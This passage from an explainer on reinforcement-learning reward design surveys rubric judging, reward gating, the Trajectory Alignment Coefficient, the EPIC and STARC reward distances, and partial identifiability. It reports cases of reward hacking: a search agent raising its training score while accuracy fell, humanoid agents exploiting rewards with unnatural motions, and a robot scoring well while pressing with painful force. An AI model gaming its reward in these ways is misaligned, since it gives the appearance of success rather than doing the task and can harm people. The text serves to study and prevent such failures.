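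The judge can also mark answers wrongly. Fan and Yoon describe a patient who asks how often to have check-ups after a stent operation. The rubric requires the model to ask where the patient lives. The model only mentions that guidelines differ between regions, but the judge marks the criterion as satisfied, an error Fan and Yoon call Vacuous Credit. If the judge gives the same mark to an answer that asks the question and one that doesn't, the criterion adds the same amount to both rewards, whatever its weight.

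To measure how often judges credit answers that don't meet a criterion, the researchers took 1,000 answers that had received credit for a criterion and removed everything that satisfied it, leaving only general statements. GPT-4o-mini still gave credit in 82.0% of cases and GPT-5.4-mini in 69.8%. When they trained models with these judges, the training reward rose while scores from three stronger judges fell.

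In their method, the judge gives three scores for each criterion: whether the answer satisfies it, whether the required content is present and whether the evidence supports it. The lowest of the three becomes the score for that criterion. An answer with scores of 0.9, 0.1 and 0.8 gets 0.1, so a generous overall impression can't make up for missing content. The method also rewrites vague criteria, for example by changing "considers the patient's location" to "asks for the patient's location".

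On PubMedQA, a test of biomedical questions, the full method was 6.0 to 20.4 percentage points more accurate than ordinary GRPO. Much of this gap may have little to do with the rubric, because the best alternative training algorithm came within 0.2 to 1.8 points of the full method. Removing the evidence checks measures their value more directly, and it lowered scores by 1.2 points on one medical test and 2.6 on another, in single training runs.

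### Gating

The groups and the three scores both make one part of a reward depend on another. A gate is a factor that lets one term count toward the reward only if another is satisfied. In *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, Verma (2026) used a gate after a weighted sum had gone wrong in training an agent to answer questions with a search tool.

The sum had five terms. The first, F1, scored from 0 to 1 how closely the wording of the agent's answer matched the correct one. The second rewarded answers based on the retrieved text. The other three penalised the number of searches, repeated searches and malformed commands. Each term counted whether or not the answer was correct.

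After 500 training steps, the agent answered an average of 26.8% of test questions correctly. After 1,000 steps, this fell to 19.9%, even though the training score rose to about 0.50. The agent had learned to search sparingly and give answers that resembled the retrieved text, which was easier than answering correctly. Training broke down completely around step 1,302. Verma suspected that the agent was running out of space for its answers and doubled the limit, but training broke down again.

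The new reward was

reward = F1 + g × (other terms), where g = F1 ÷ (1 + exp(−F1))

The gate g is 0 when F1 is 0, 0.31 when F1 is 0.5 and 0.73 when F1 is 1. Suppose one answer is wrong, with an F1 of 0, but gets 0.6 from the other terms, and another has an F1 of 0.7 but loses 0.2 for inefficient searching. Without the gate, the wrong answer gets 0.6 and the better one gets 0.5. The gate multiplies the other terms by g, so the wrong answer gets 0 and the better one gets 0.7 − 0.47 × 0.2 ≈ 0.61.

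Verma argues that changing the weights would only have moved the loophole. Very small weights on the other terms would have prevented the reversal in this example but given the agent little reason to search well. A gate allows larger weights, because the agent can't collect the rewards from those terms without getting at least part of the answer right.

Other experiments support keeping the extra terms as well as the gate. With F1 alone, the agent searched excessively and training broke down. Without the gate, training continued but worked less well. The full method's accuracy is unclear, because two evaluations of the best agent, which combined the gate with other improvements, averaged about 30.8% and 23.1%, and Verma does not yet know why they differ.

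When penalties are gated, a completely wrong answer receives none, so a correct answer with large penalties can score lower than a completely wrong one. For example, a correct answer whose penalties add up to 1.5 gets 1 − 0.73 × 1.5 ≈ −0.10. The designer therefore has to limit the total penalty or leave penalties for serious harm outside the gate.

A gate also makes rewards rarer. If the agent hardly ever gets an answer partly right, the gate stays closed and the agent learns nothing from the other terms. Zhou and Li suspected a similar problem in their ObstructedMaze reward machine, which required an unlocked door before moving on. Verma suggests first training the agent on example answers, giving partial credit, or starting with easier questions, so that the gate opens often enough for the agent to learn.

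## Checking the numbers and deciding whether the structure is at fault

A designer who has a full set of numbers can check some of their consequences before training an agent and others only afterwards. The early checks are quick and can avoid a training run that takes days.

### Searching for loops

A loop is any sequence of actions that returns the agent to where it started. If its discounted rewards add up to more than zero, the agent can gain by repeating it, as in the key loop. In a reward machine, the designer can list the cycles of transitions and add up the rewards on each. Standing still is also a loop, so a small bonus on every step shows up in this check. If the environment is small enough, the designer can use a planning algorithm to compute the best policy exactly and look at what it does.

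A loop with a positive net reward does harm only if it earns more than doing the task. In Zhou and Li's hand-set reward machine for KeyCorridor, opening and closing the same door earns 0.1 − 0.099 = 0.001 per round with a discount rate of 0.99, or about 0.05 in total if the agent never stops. Unlocking the locked door earns 0.5, so this loop is harmless. Agents still made no progress with those rewards, so a reward function can pass the loop check and still fail.

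### Ranking a few trajectories

The designer can also compare the reward function with a person's judgement of whole trajectories. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, propose a score for this, the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient (TAC). A person ranks some trajectories, the reward function ranks the same ones by their returns, and the score measures how well the two rankings agree:

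TAC = (P − Q) ÷ √((P + Q + X)(P + Q + Y))

P is the number of pairs that the two rankings put in the same order, and Q is the number they put in opposite orders. X is the number of pairs tied only under the reward function, and Y is the number tied only in the person's ranking. Booth et al. used Kendall's tau, and this formula is a version of it that allows for ties.

In the paper's example, a car's return is 10 for a safe trip, 0 for staying parked and −50 for a crash. The fourth case is a risky car that completes 90% of its trips and crashes on the rest, so its average return is 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4.

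| Item | Return | Rank by return | Person's rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe trip | 10 | 1 | 1 |
| Risky car | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| Parked car | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| Crash | −50 | 4 | 4 |

Four items make six pairs, and the rankings disagree only about the risky car and the parked car, so TAC is (5 − 1) ÷ 6 ≈ 0.67. Raising the crash penalty to 90 makes the two cars tie, and TAC becomes 5 ÷ √(6 × 5) ≈ 0.91. TAC is 1 for any larger penalty.

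A penalty of 91 and a penalty of 1,000,000 therefore get the same perfect score. They would rank a car that crashes once in 10,000 trips differently, but no such car is on the list. TAC tests only the trade-offs in the chosen trajectories, so the designer should choose trajectories that include the most important trade-offs.

Multiplying all the rewards by a positive constant doesn't change TAC. Muslimani and colleagues prove that, in tasks that never end, potential-based shaping doesn't change it either, as long as the trajectories in each pair have the same distribution of starting states. To get varied trajectories, they suggest partly training agents on several reward functions. In the hunger and thirst task, scores based on 12 trajectories were highly correlated with scores based on 1,200, so the ranking doesn't have to take long.

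### Does the score help designers?

Muslimani and colleagues tested TAC with 11 people with reinforcement learning experience. In each round, participants saw an expert's ranking of 12 trajectories, then chose between two reward functions for the hunger and thirst task. They picked the one that trained better agents 65% of the time when they saw only the reward functions, 93% when they also saw each function's TAC, and 95% when they saw both TAC and a chart of the two rankings. Participants also reported a lower mental workload with TAC. The "expert" ranking came from the task's own score, so it was correct by construction. A person who ranks trajectories carelessly would get a misleading TAC.

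Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026), in *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, gave practitioners the harder job of setting the weights themselves. The reward function had eight weights and was for Lunar Lander, a task in which an agent has to land a spacecraft between two flags. One of the researchers acted as the expert and compared 148 pairs of video clips, and the participants saw 15 of those pairs. All 11 participants could see the return of every clip under their current weights, and six also saw TAC.

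Agents trained on the final weights landed on the pad in an average of 63% of runs in the group with TAC and 20% in the group without it, with standard errors of 18 and 20 percentage points. The group without TAC had five people, so its average and standard error are possible only if one person's weights worked almost every time and the other four people's almost never did. The difference between the groups was statistically significant, but if one more person without TAC had chosen weights that worked, that group's average would have doubled.

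The group without TAC could already check each pair by comparing two returns, so the benefit came from seeing a single number that summarised all 15 comparisons. Tuning with TAC was still laborious. Participants changed their weights 44 times on average, compared with 50 times without it.

### Fitting weights to the score

An algorithm can do the tuning instead. TAC jumps whenever a pair changes order and is flat in between, so an algorithm can't follow its gradient. The same paper replaces it with a smooth version, Soft-TAC, which is the average over all pairs of

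tanh(α × (return of the preferred trajectory − return of the other))

The function tanh rises smoothly from −1 to 1, and α sets how steeply. The training loss is 1 minus this average.

Soft-TAC differs from the usual Bradley–Terry loss mainly in how it treats pairs that the current weights rank badly wrong. Suppose α is 1, and the weights give the wrong trajectory a return that is higher by 0.5 in one pair and by 3 in another. The strength with which each pair pulls on the difference in returns is

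| Loss | Wrong by 0.5 | Wrong by 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry | 0.62 | 0.95 |
| Soft-TAC | 0.79 | 0.01 |

The second pair has almost no effect on Soft-TAC, which is useful if the person made a mistake or judged by something that no feature measures. In Gran Turismo 7, Muslimani and colleagues fitted the weight on progress along the track to 1,429 comparisons in which the faster lap was always the better one. The usual loss gave a weight of 0.5, because the pairs it couldn't rank correctly offset the effect of the others. Soft-TAC gave a weight of 7.0. Agents trained with that weight had an average best lap of 270.7 seconds, compared with 277.7 seconds for the usual loss and 276.0 for the default weight of 1.0.

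In Lunar Lander, 70% of runs ended in successful landings with weights fitted using Soft-TAC, compared with 50% with weights fitted using the usual loss. This difference could easily be due to chance. With the environment's own reward function, 100% of runs succeeded, so neither method found the best weights.

Ignoring the pairs that don't fit is a disadvantage when a designer suspects the structure is wrong, because those pairs are the evidence that a term is missing. It is worth listing them after fitting and watching their clips again.

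### Distances between reward functions

Sometimes a designer has two sets of numbers, for example one inferred from demonstrations and one from comparisons, and wants to know whether they are equivalent. Comparing the numbers directly is misleading, because rescaling and shaping can make equivalent reward functions look very different. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) introduced a distance called EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison) that removes both effects without training an agent.

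EPIC starts by adjusting the reward for moving from state s to state s′ with action a:

adjusted reward = R(s, a, s′) + γM(s′) − M(s) − γM

M(s) is the average reward for leaving state s with a random action and arriving in a random state, and M is the average over all starting states. The adjustment cancels any potential-based shaping. Suppose there are only two states, with and without the key, and the reward function consists of nothing but shaping, with a potential of 1 for having the key and a discount rate of 0.9. Picking up the key earns 0.9, dropping it earns −1, keeping it earns −0.1 and staying without it earns 0. The average is 0.45 from the state without the key, −0.55 from the state with it, and −0.05 overall. The adjusted reward for picking up the key is

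0.9 + 0.9 × (−0.55) − 0.45 − 0.9 × (−0.05) = 0

and the other three adjusted rewards are also 0.

EPIC then computes the correlation ρ between the two adjusted reward functions over a sample of transitions. The distance between them is √((1 − ρ) ÷ 2), which is 0 for equivalent reward functions, about 0.71 for unrelated ones and 1 for opposite ones.

The result depends on which transitions are in the sample. Gleave and colleagues showed this in a maze, using a reward function they called Mirage. It matched the true reward everywhere except near one remote spot, where the reward was higher than at the goal. They sampled transitions from a random agent, an expert and a mixture of the two, then trained new agents on each reward function and measured their return under the true reward.

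| Reward function | Distance, random agent | Distance, expert | Distance, mixture | True return after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | −5.2 |
| Learned from comparisons | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.06 | −5.6 |
| Learned by an adversarial method | 0.57 | 0.52 | 0.40 | −27.3 |
| Mirage | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.40 | −30.4 |

The random agent and the expert both went near the remote spot too rarely to reveal the problem. A trained agent will look for such places, so the sample should cover a wide range of plausible behaviour.

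Even with a good sample, the distance can give too little weight to rare events. As with the collision penalties in Gran Turismo, two reward functions can have a correlation of 0.99, and so a distance of only about 0.07, although only one penalises crashes. Gleave and colleagues prove a limit on how much return an agent can lose by following the wrong reward function, and the limit shrinks with the distance. But with a discount rate of 0.99 and a distance of 0.07, the limit is at least 110 times the typical size of a reward. An agent that received a typical reward on every step forever would collect a discounted total of only 100 times that size, so the limit rules out very little.

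EPIC also ignores which transitions are possible. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) points out that the adjustment evaluates a learned reward function on transitions unlike any in its training data, where its values are unreliable. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) states that the adjustment can leave some of the shaping in place when the sample contains few transitions.

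*STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) introduced a family of distances that take the environment's transition probabilities into account. If an action leads to two outcomes equally often, rewarding one with 1 and the other with 0 gives every policy the same expected return as rewarding both with 0.5. STARC treats these rewards as equivalent, and its distance is 0 exactly when two reward functions rank all policies in the same order. In a test with 49,152 pairs of reward functions in small random environments, STARC's distance had a correlation of 0.86 with the return lost by optimising the wrong one, compared with 0.78 for EPIC. In a larger environment, where the distance had to be estimated from samples, a shaped copy of the true reward came out at about 0.9 instead of 0, and the exact opposite of the true reward came out at 1.7. The estimates ranked the reward functions correctly,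 but their absolute sizes were of little use.

### Checks after training

If a trained agent behaves badly, the designer can compare its return with that of a trajectory in which the task goes well, such as a demonstration. If the bad behaviour has the higher return, the reward function is wrong, and better training would make the agent worse. If the good trajectory has the higher return, the agent failed to find it. In Door-Key, for example, an agent that avoids the door may earn 0, while fetching the key and reaching the goal would earn 1.33. The reward function ranks these two trajectories correctly, so the agent needs more guidance or a different learning algorithm.

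One agent that behaves well is weak evidence that a reward function works, because the run may have been lucky. A reward function that trains a good agent in half of all runs has an even chance of succeeding once, but it would succeed ten times in a row only about once in 1,000 attempts. It also helps to test more than one algorithm, since Booth et al. found a reward function that worked with DDQN and failed completely with A2C. Muslimani and colleagues tested their reward functions for the hunger and thirst task with three algorithms, 18 combinations of settings and ten random seeds, which took 540 runs for each reward function. That many runs are feasible in a 4 × 4 grid, but with a robot, two algorithms and a few seeds may be all that is practical.

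New agents trained to check the inferred rewards should start from scratch, especially when the rewards come from an adversarial method. In Gleave and colleagues' maze, the agent trained alongside the reward function did well, with a true return of −5.4, but new agents trained on the finished reward function got −27.3. The learned rewards were apparently reasonable for the transitions the original agent made, but not for those an untrained agent makes.

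Lastly, the designer can change the environment by moving the walls, making the floor slippery or blocking the usual route, then train new agents with the same numbers. Gleave and colleagues give the example of a person who prefers A to B and B to C, while the learned reward function ranks A first and B last. As long as A is available, the agent goes to A and nobody notices the error. If A becomes unreachable, the agent goes to C, even though the person prefers B.

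### What repeated revision does

If a check fails, the usual response is to change the numbers and try again. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) examines this process when a language model does the revising. It puts published methods into a common framework and compares six of them on 21 simulated robot tasks. Most of the methods generated eight reward functions per round for five rounds.

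Later rounds brought smaller improvements. The researchers think this is because most of the reward functions were weighted sums, and the later rounds mostly adjusted the weights instead of making large changes to the structure.

They also used EPIC to measure whether the reward functions moved closer to the reference reward that comes with each environment. On ten manipulation tasks, four methods started at distances of roughly 0.2 to 0.3, compared with 0.65 for random reward functions. Over five rounds, the average distance rose slightly for every method. The distance fell significantly in only 1 of the 40 combinations of method and task, and rose significantly in 10. Agents trained on reward functions closer to the reference didn't score better either. The correlation between distance and score was −0.08.

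Revision can therefore produce better agents without bringing the numbers closer to a particular target. This isn't necessarily a fault, since agents can learn the same task from many different reward functions. But a rising score doesn't guarantee that the numbers are getting closer to what people want. The transitions in this analysis came from competent agents, so the distances are also weak evidence of how the reward functions would behave on other kinds of transitions.

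Two of the researchers rated videos of the trained agents. On a set of simulated humanoid tasks, 9 of 67 agents earned more than 75% of the maximum reference reward, and the raters judged the movements of all nine unnatural. Two hand-written policies earned similar amounts by hopping backwards and rocking in place. A robot meant to scratch a patient's itch scored well even though it pressed on the arm at one point with over 3,000 newtons, enough to cause severe pain. The study is small, with only two raters, but these failures are obvious. At least one check that plays no part in the revisions, such as watching the agent or measuring the force it uses, is therefore worth keeping.

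### Different numbers that fit the same evidence

More than one reward function may pass all these checks. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) call this problem partial identifiability and analyse it in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*. Often several reward functions fit the evidence equally well, and even unlimited evidence of the same kind wouldn't distinguish between them. Which reward functions can't be told apart depends on the kind of evidence.

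| Change to the reward function | Evidence that fits equally well | When the change matters |
|---|---|---|
| Multiply every reward by a positive constant | Demonstrations and comparisons without errors | When another reward with a fixed scale is added |
| Add potential-based shaping | Demonstrations, and comparisons of complete runs from the same start | When agents have limited time to learn |
| Change the order of outcomes below the best one | Demonstrations of the best behaviour | When the best outcome becomes unavailable |
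| Change the weight of a feature that never varies in the data | All of it | When the feature varies |

The first two changes don't affect the best policy, so the other two are the reason numbers that fit one environment can fail in another. Suppose a short path runs along a cliff, a detour has a penalty of 1, and nobody ever slips. Experts take the short path whether the penalty for falling is 2 or 4, so their demonstrations fit both values. If the ground becomes slippery and the chance of falling is 30%, the short path has an expected penalty of 0.6 if falling is set at 2 and 1.2 if it is set at 4, so the agent takes the detour only in the second case.

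*Scalable Multi-Task Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) measured this kind of failure in a simulated recommendation system. The researchers inferred reward functions from behaviour, then changed what the system could recommend so that good policies led to rarely visited states. For two existing methods, each additional 10% of time spent in states the data didn't cover lowered the return by about 17 percentage points. The paper's method, which learns from many tasks together, showed no clear decline.

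A designer can prevent some of these failures by collecting demonstrations under different conditions. On slippery ground, an expert's choice between the cliff path and the detour would show whether the penalty for falling is greater than 3.3. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) presents an algorithm that automates the choice of conditions. It goes through all the available environments to get a first estimate, then chooses the environments where more demonstrations should reduce the remaining uncertainty most. In the experiments, this greatly reduced the number of demonstrations needed to learn a reward function that transfers.

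### Choosing among the numbers that fit

A designer who can't get more evidence can still find out how much the uncertainty matters. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, treat each demonstration or comparison as a constraint and keep every reward function that satisfies all of them. They then choose the answer whose worst possible error is smallest, whereas most methods pick one of these reward functions more or less arbitrarily.

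In one example, a fictional person, Alice, gives different values to the balls, squares and triangles on a three-lane road. The algorithm has to estimate how much more she values a policy of always steering right than one of always steering left. Under her true values, the difference is 0.39. After six pieces of feedback, the reward functions that still fit give differences from −0.62 to 1.02. Choosing the midpoint, 0.2, minimises the largest possible error, which is then 0.82. An arbitrary choice from that range could be wrong by up to 1.64.

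The range may be more useful than the midpoint. It includes both negative and positive values, so the six pieces of feedback don't determine which policy Alice prefers. If the whole range were above zero, we would know which policy she prefers without knowing her exact values. A designer could compute this range for two candidate policies and ask for more comparisons only if it includes both negative and positive values.

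This approach assumes that the true reward function is among the candidates. If the structure is missing a term, the range can be narrow and wrong, or there may be no candidates left.

### Wrong numbers or wrong structure

Having no candidates left is a useful warning. Take a car whose reward function has two terms, one for the average gap to the car ahead and one for the number of lane changes, and a passenger who has taken three trips:

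| Trip | Average gap | Lane changes |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10 m | 4 |
| B | 30 m | 2 |
| C | 50 m | 0 |

The passenger prefers B to A, because a gap of 10 metres feels dangerous, and B to C, because other cars keep cutting into a gap of 50 metres. With a weight of w₁ on the gap and w₂ on lane changes, these preferences require

20w₁ − 2w₂ > 0 and −20w₁ + 2w₂ > 0

Adding the two inequalities gives 0 > 0, so no weights can satisfy both. B lies halfway between A and C on both features, and a weighted sum cannot rank a halfway point above both ends. If the passenger also prefers C to A, the highest TAC that any weights can reach without ties is (2 − 1) ÷ 3 ≈ 0.33.

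Adding a term for how far the average gap is from 30 metres solves the problem. This difference is 20 metres on trip A, 0 on trip B and 20 on trip C. With weights of −1 on the difference, 0.1 on the average gap and 0 on lane changes, the trips score −19, 3 and −15, which is the order the passenger wants.

With more trajectories and features, the designer can use linear programming, as Abel and colleagues did for rankings of policies. If no weights work, the solver can identify a set of comparisons that cancel each other out, as the two above do. If the reward program has holes in its conditions, an algorithm has to search through possible values for them instead, and failing to find any that work does not prove that none exist.

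The test can fail only if it uses enough comparisons. With eight weights, as in Lunar Lander, some set of weights will always fit eight comparisons whose feature differences are linearly independent, even if the answers are random. A designer should therefore use many more comparisons than weights, and set some aside to check whether the fitted weights predict their answers. Complete runs are safer than short clips here too, because the way people judge clips can make it look as if the reward function is missing a term.

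The designer can then work through the possibilities in order:

1. Look for any weights that rank all the test trajectories correctly. If there are none, show the person the conflicting pairs again, in case an answer was a mistake. If the answers stay the same, change the structure, for example by adding a feature, a memory of earlier events or a gate like the one Verma used.
2. If suitable weights exist but the current ones rank some pairs wrongly, the numbers are at fault. Fit them again and keep the structure.
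3. If the current weights rank everything correctly but a trained agent behaves badly, compare its return with that of a good trajectory. If the agent's return is higher, it has found behaviour that the test set lacked. Add that trajectory to the ranking and go back to step 1.
4. If the agent's return is lower, the reward function ranks the two correctly but the agent hasn't learned from it. Try potential-based shaping, other sub-task rewards or another learning algorithm, and check the ranking again after any change to the rewards.
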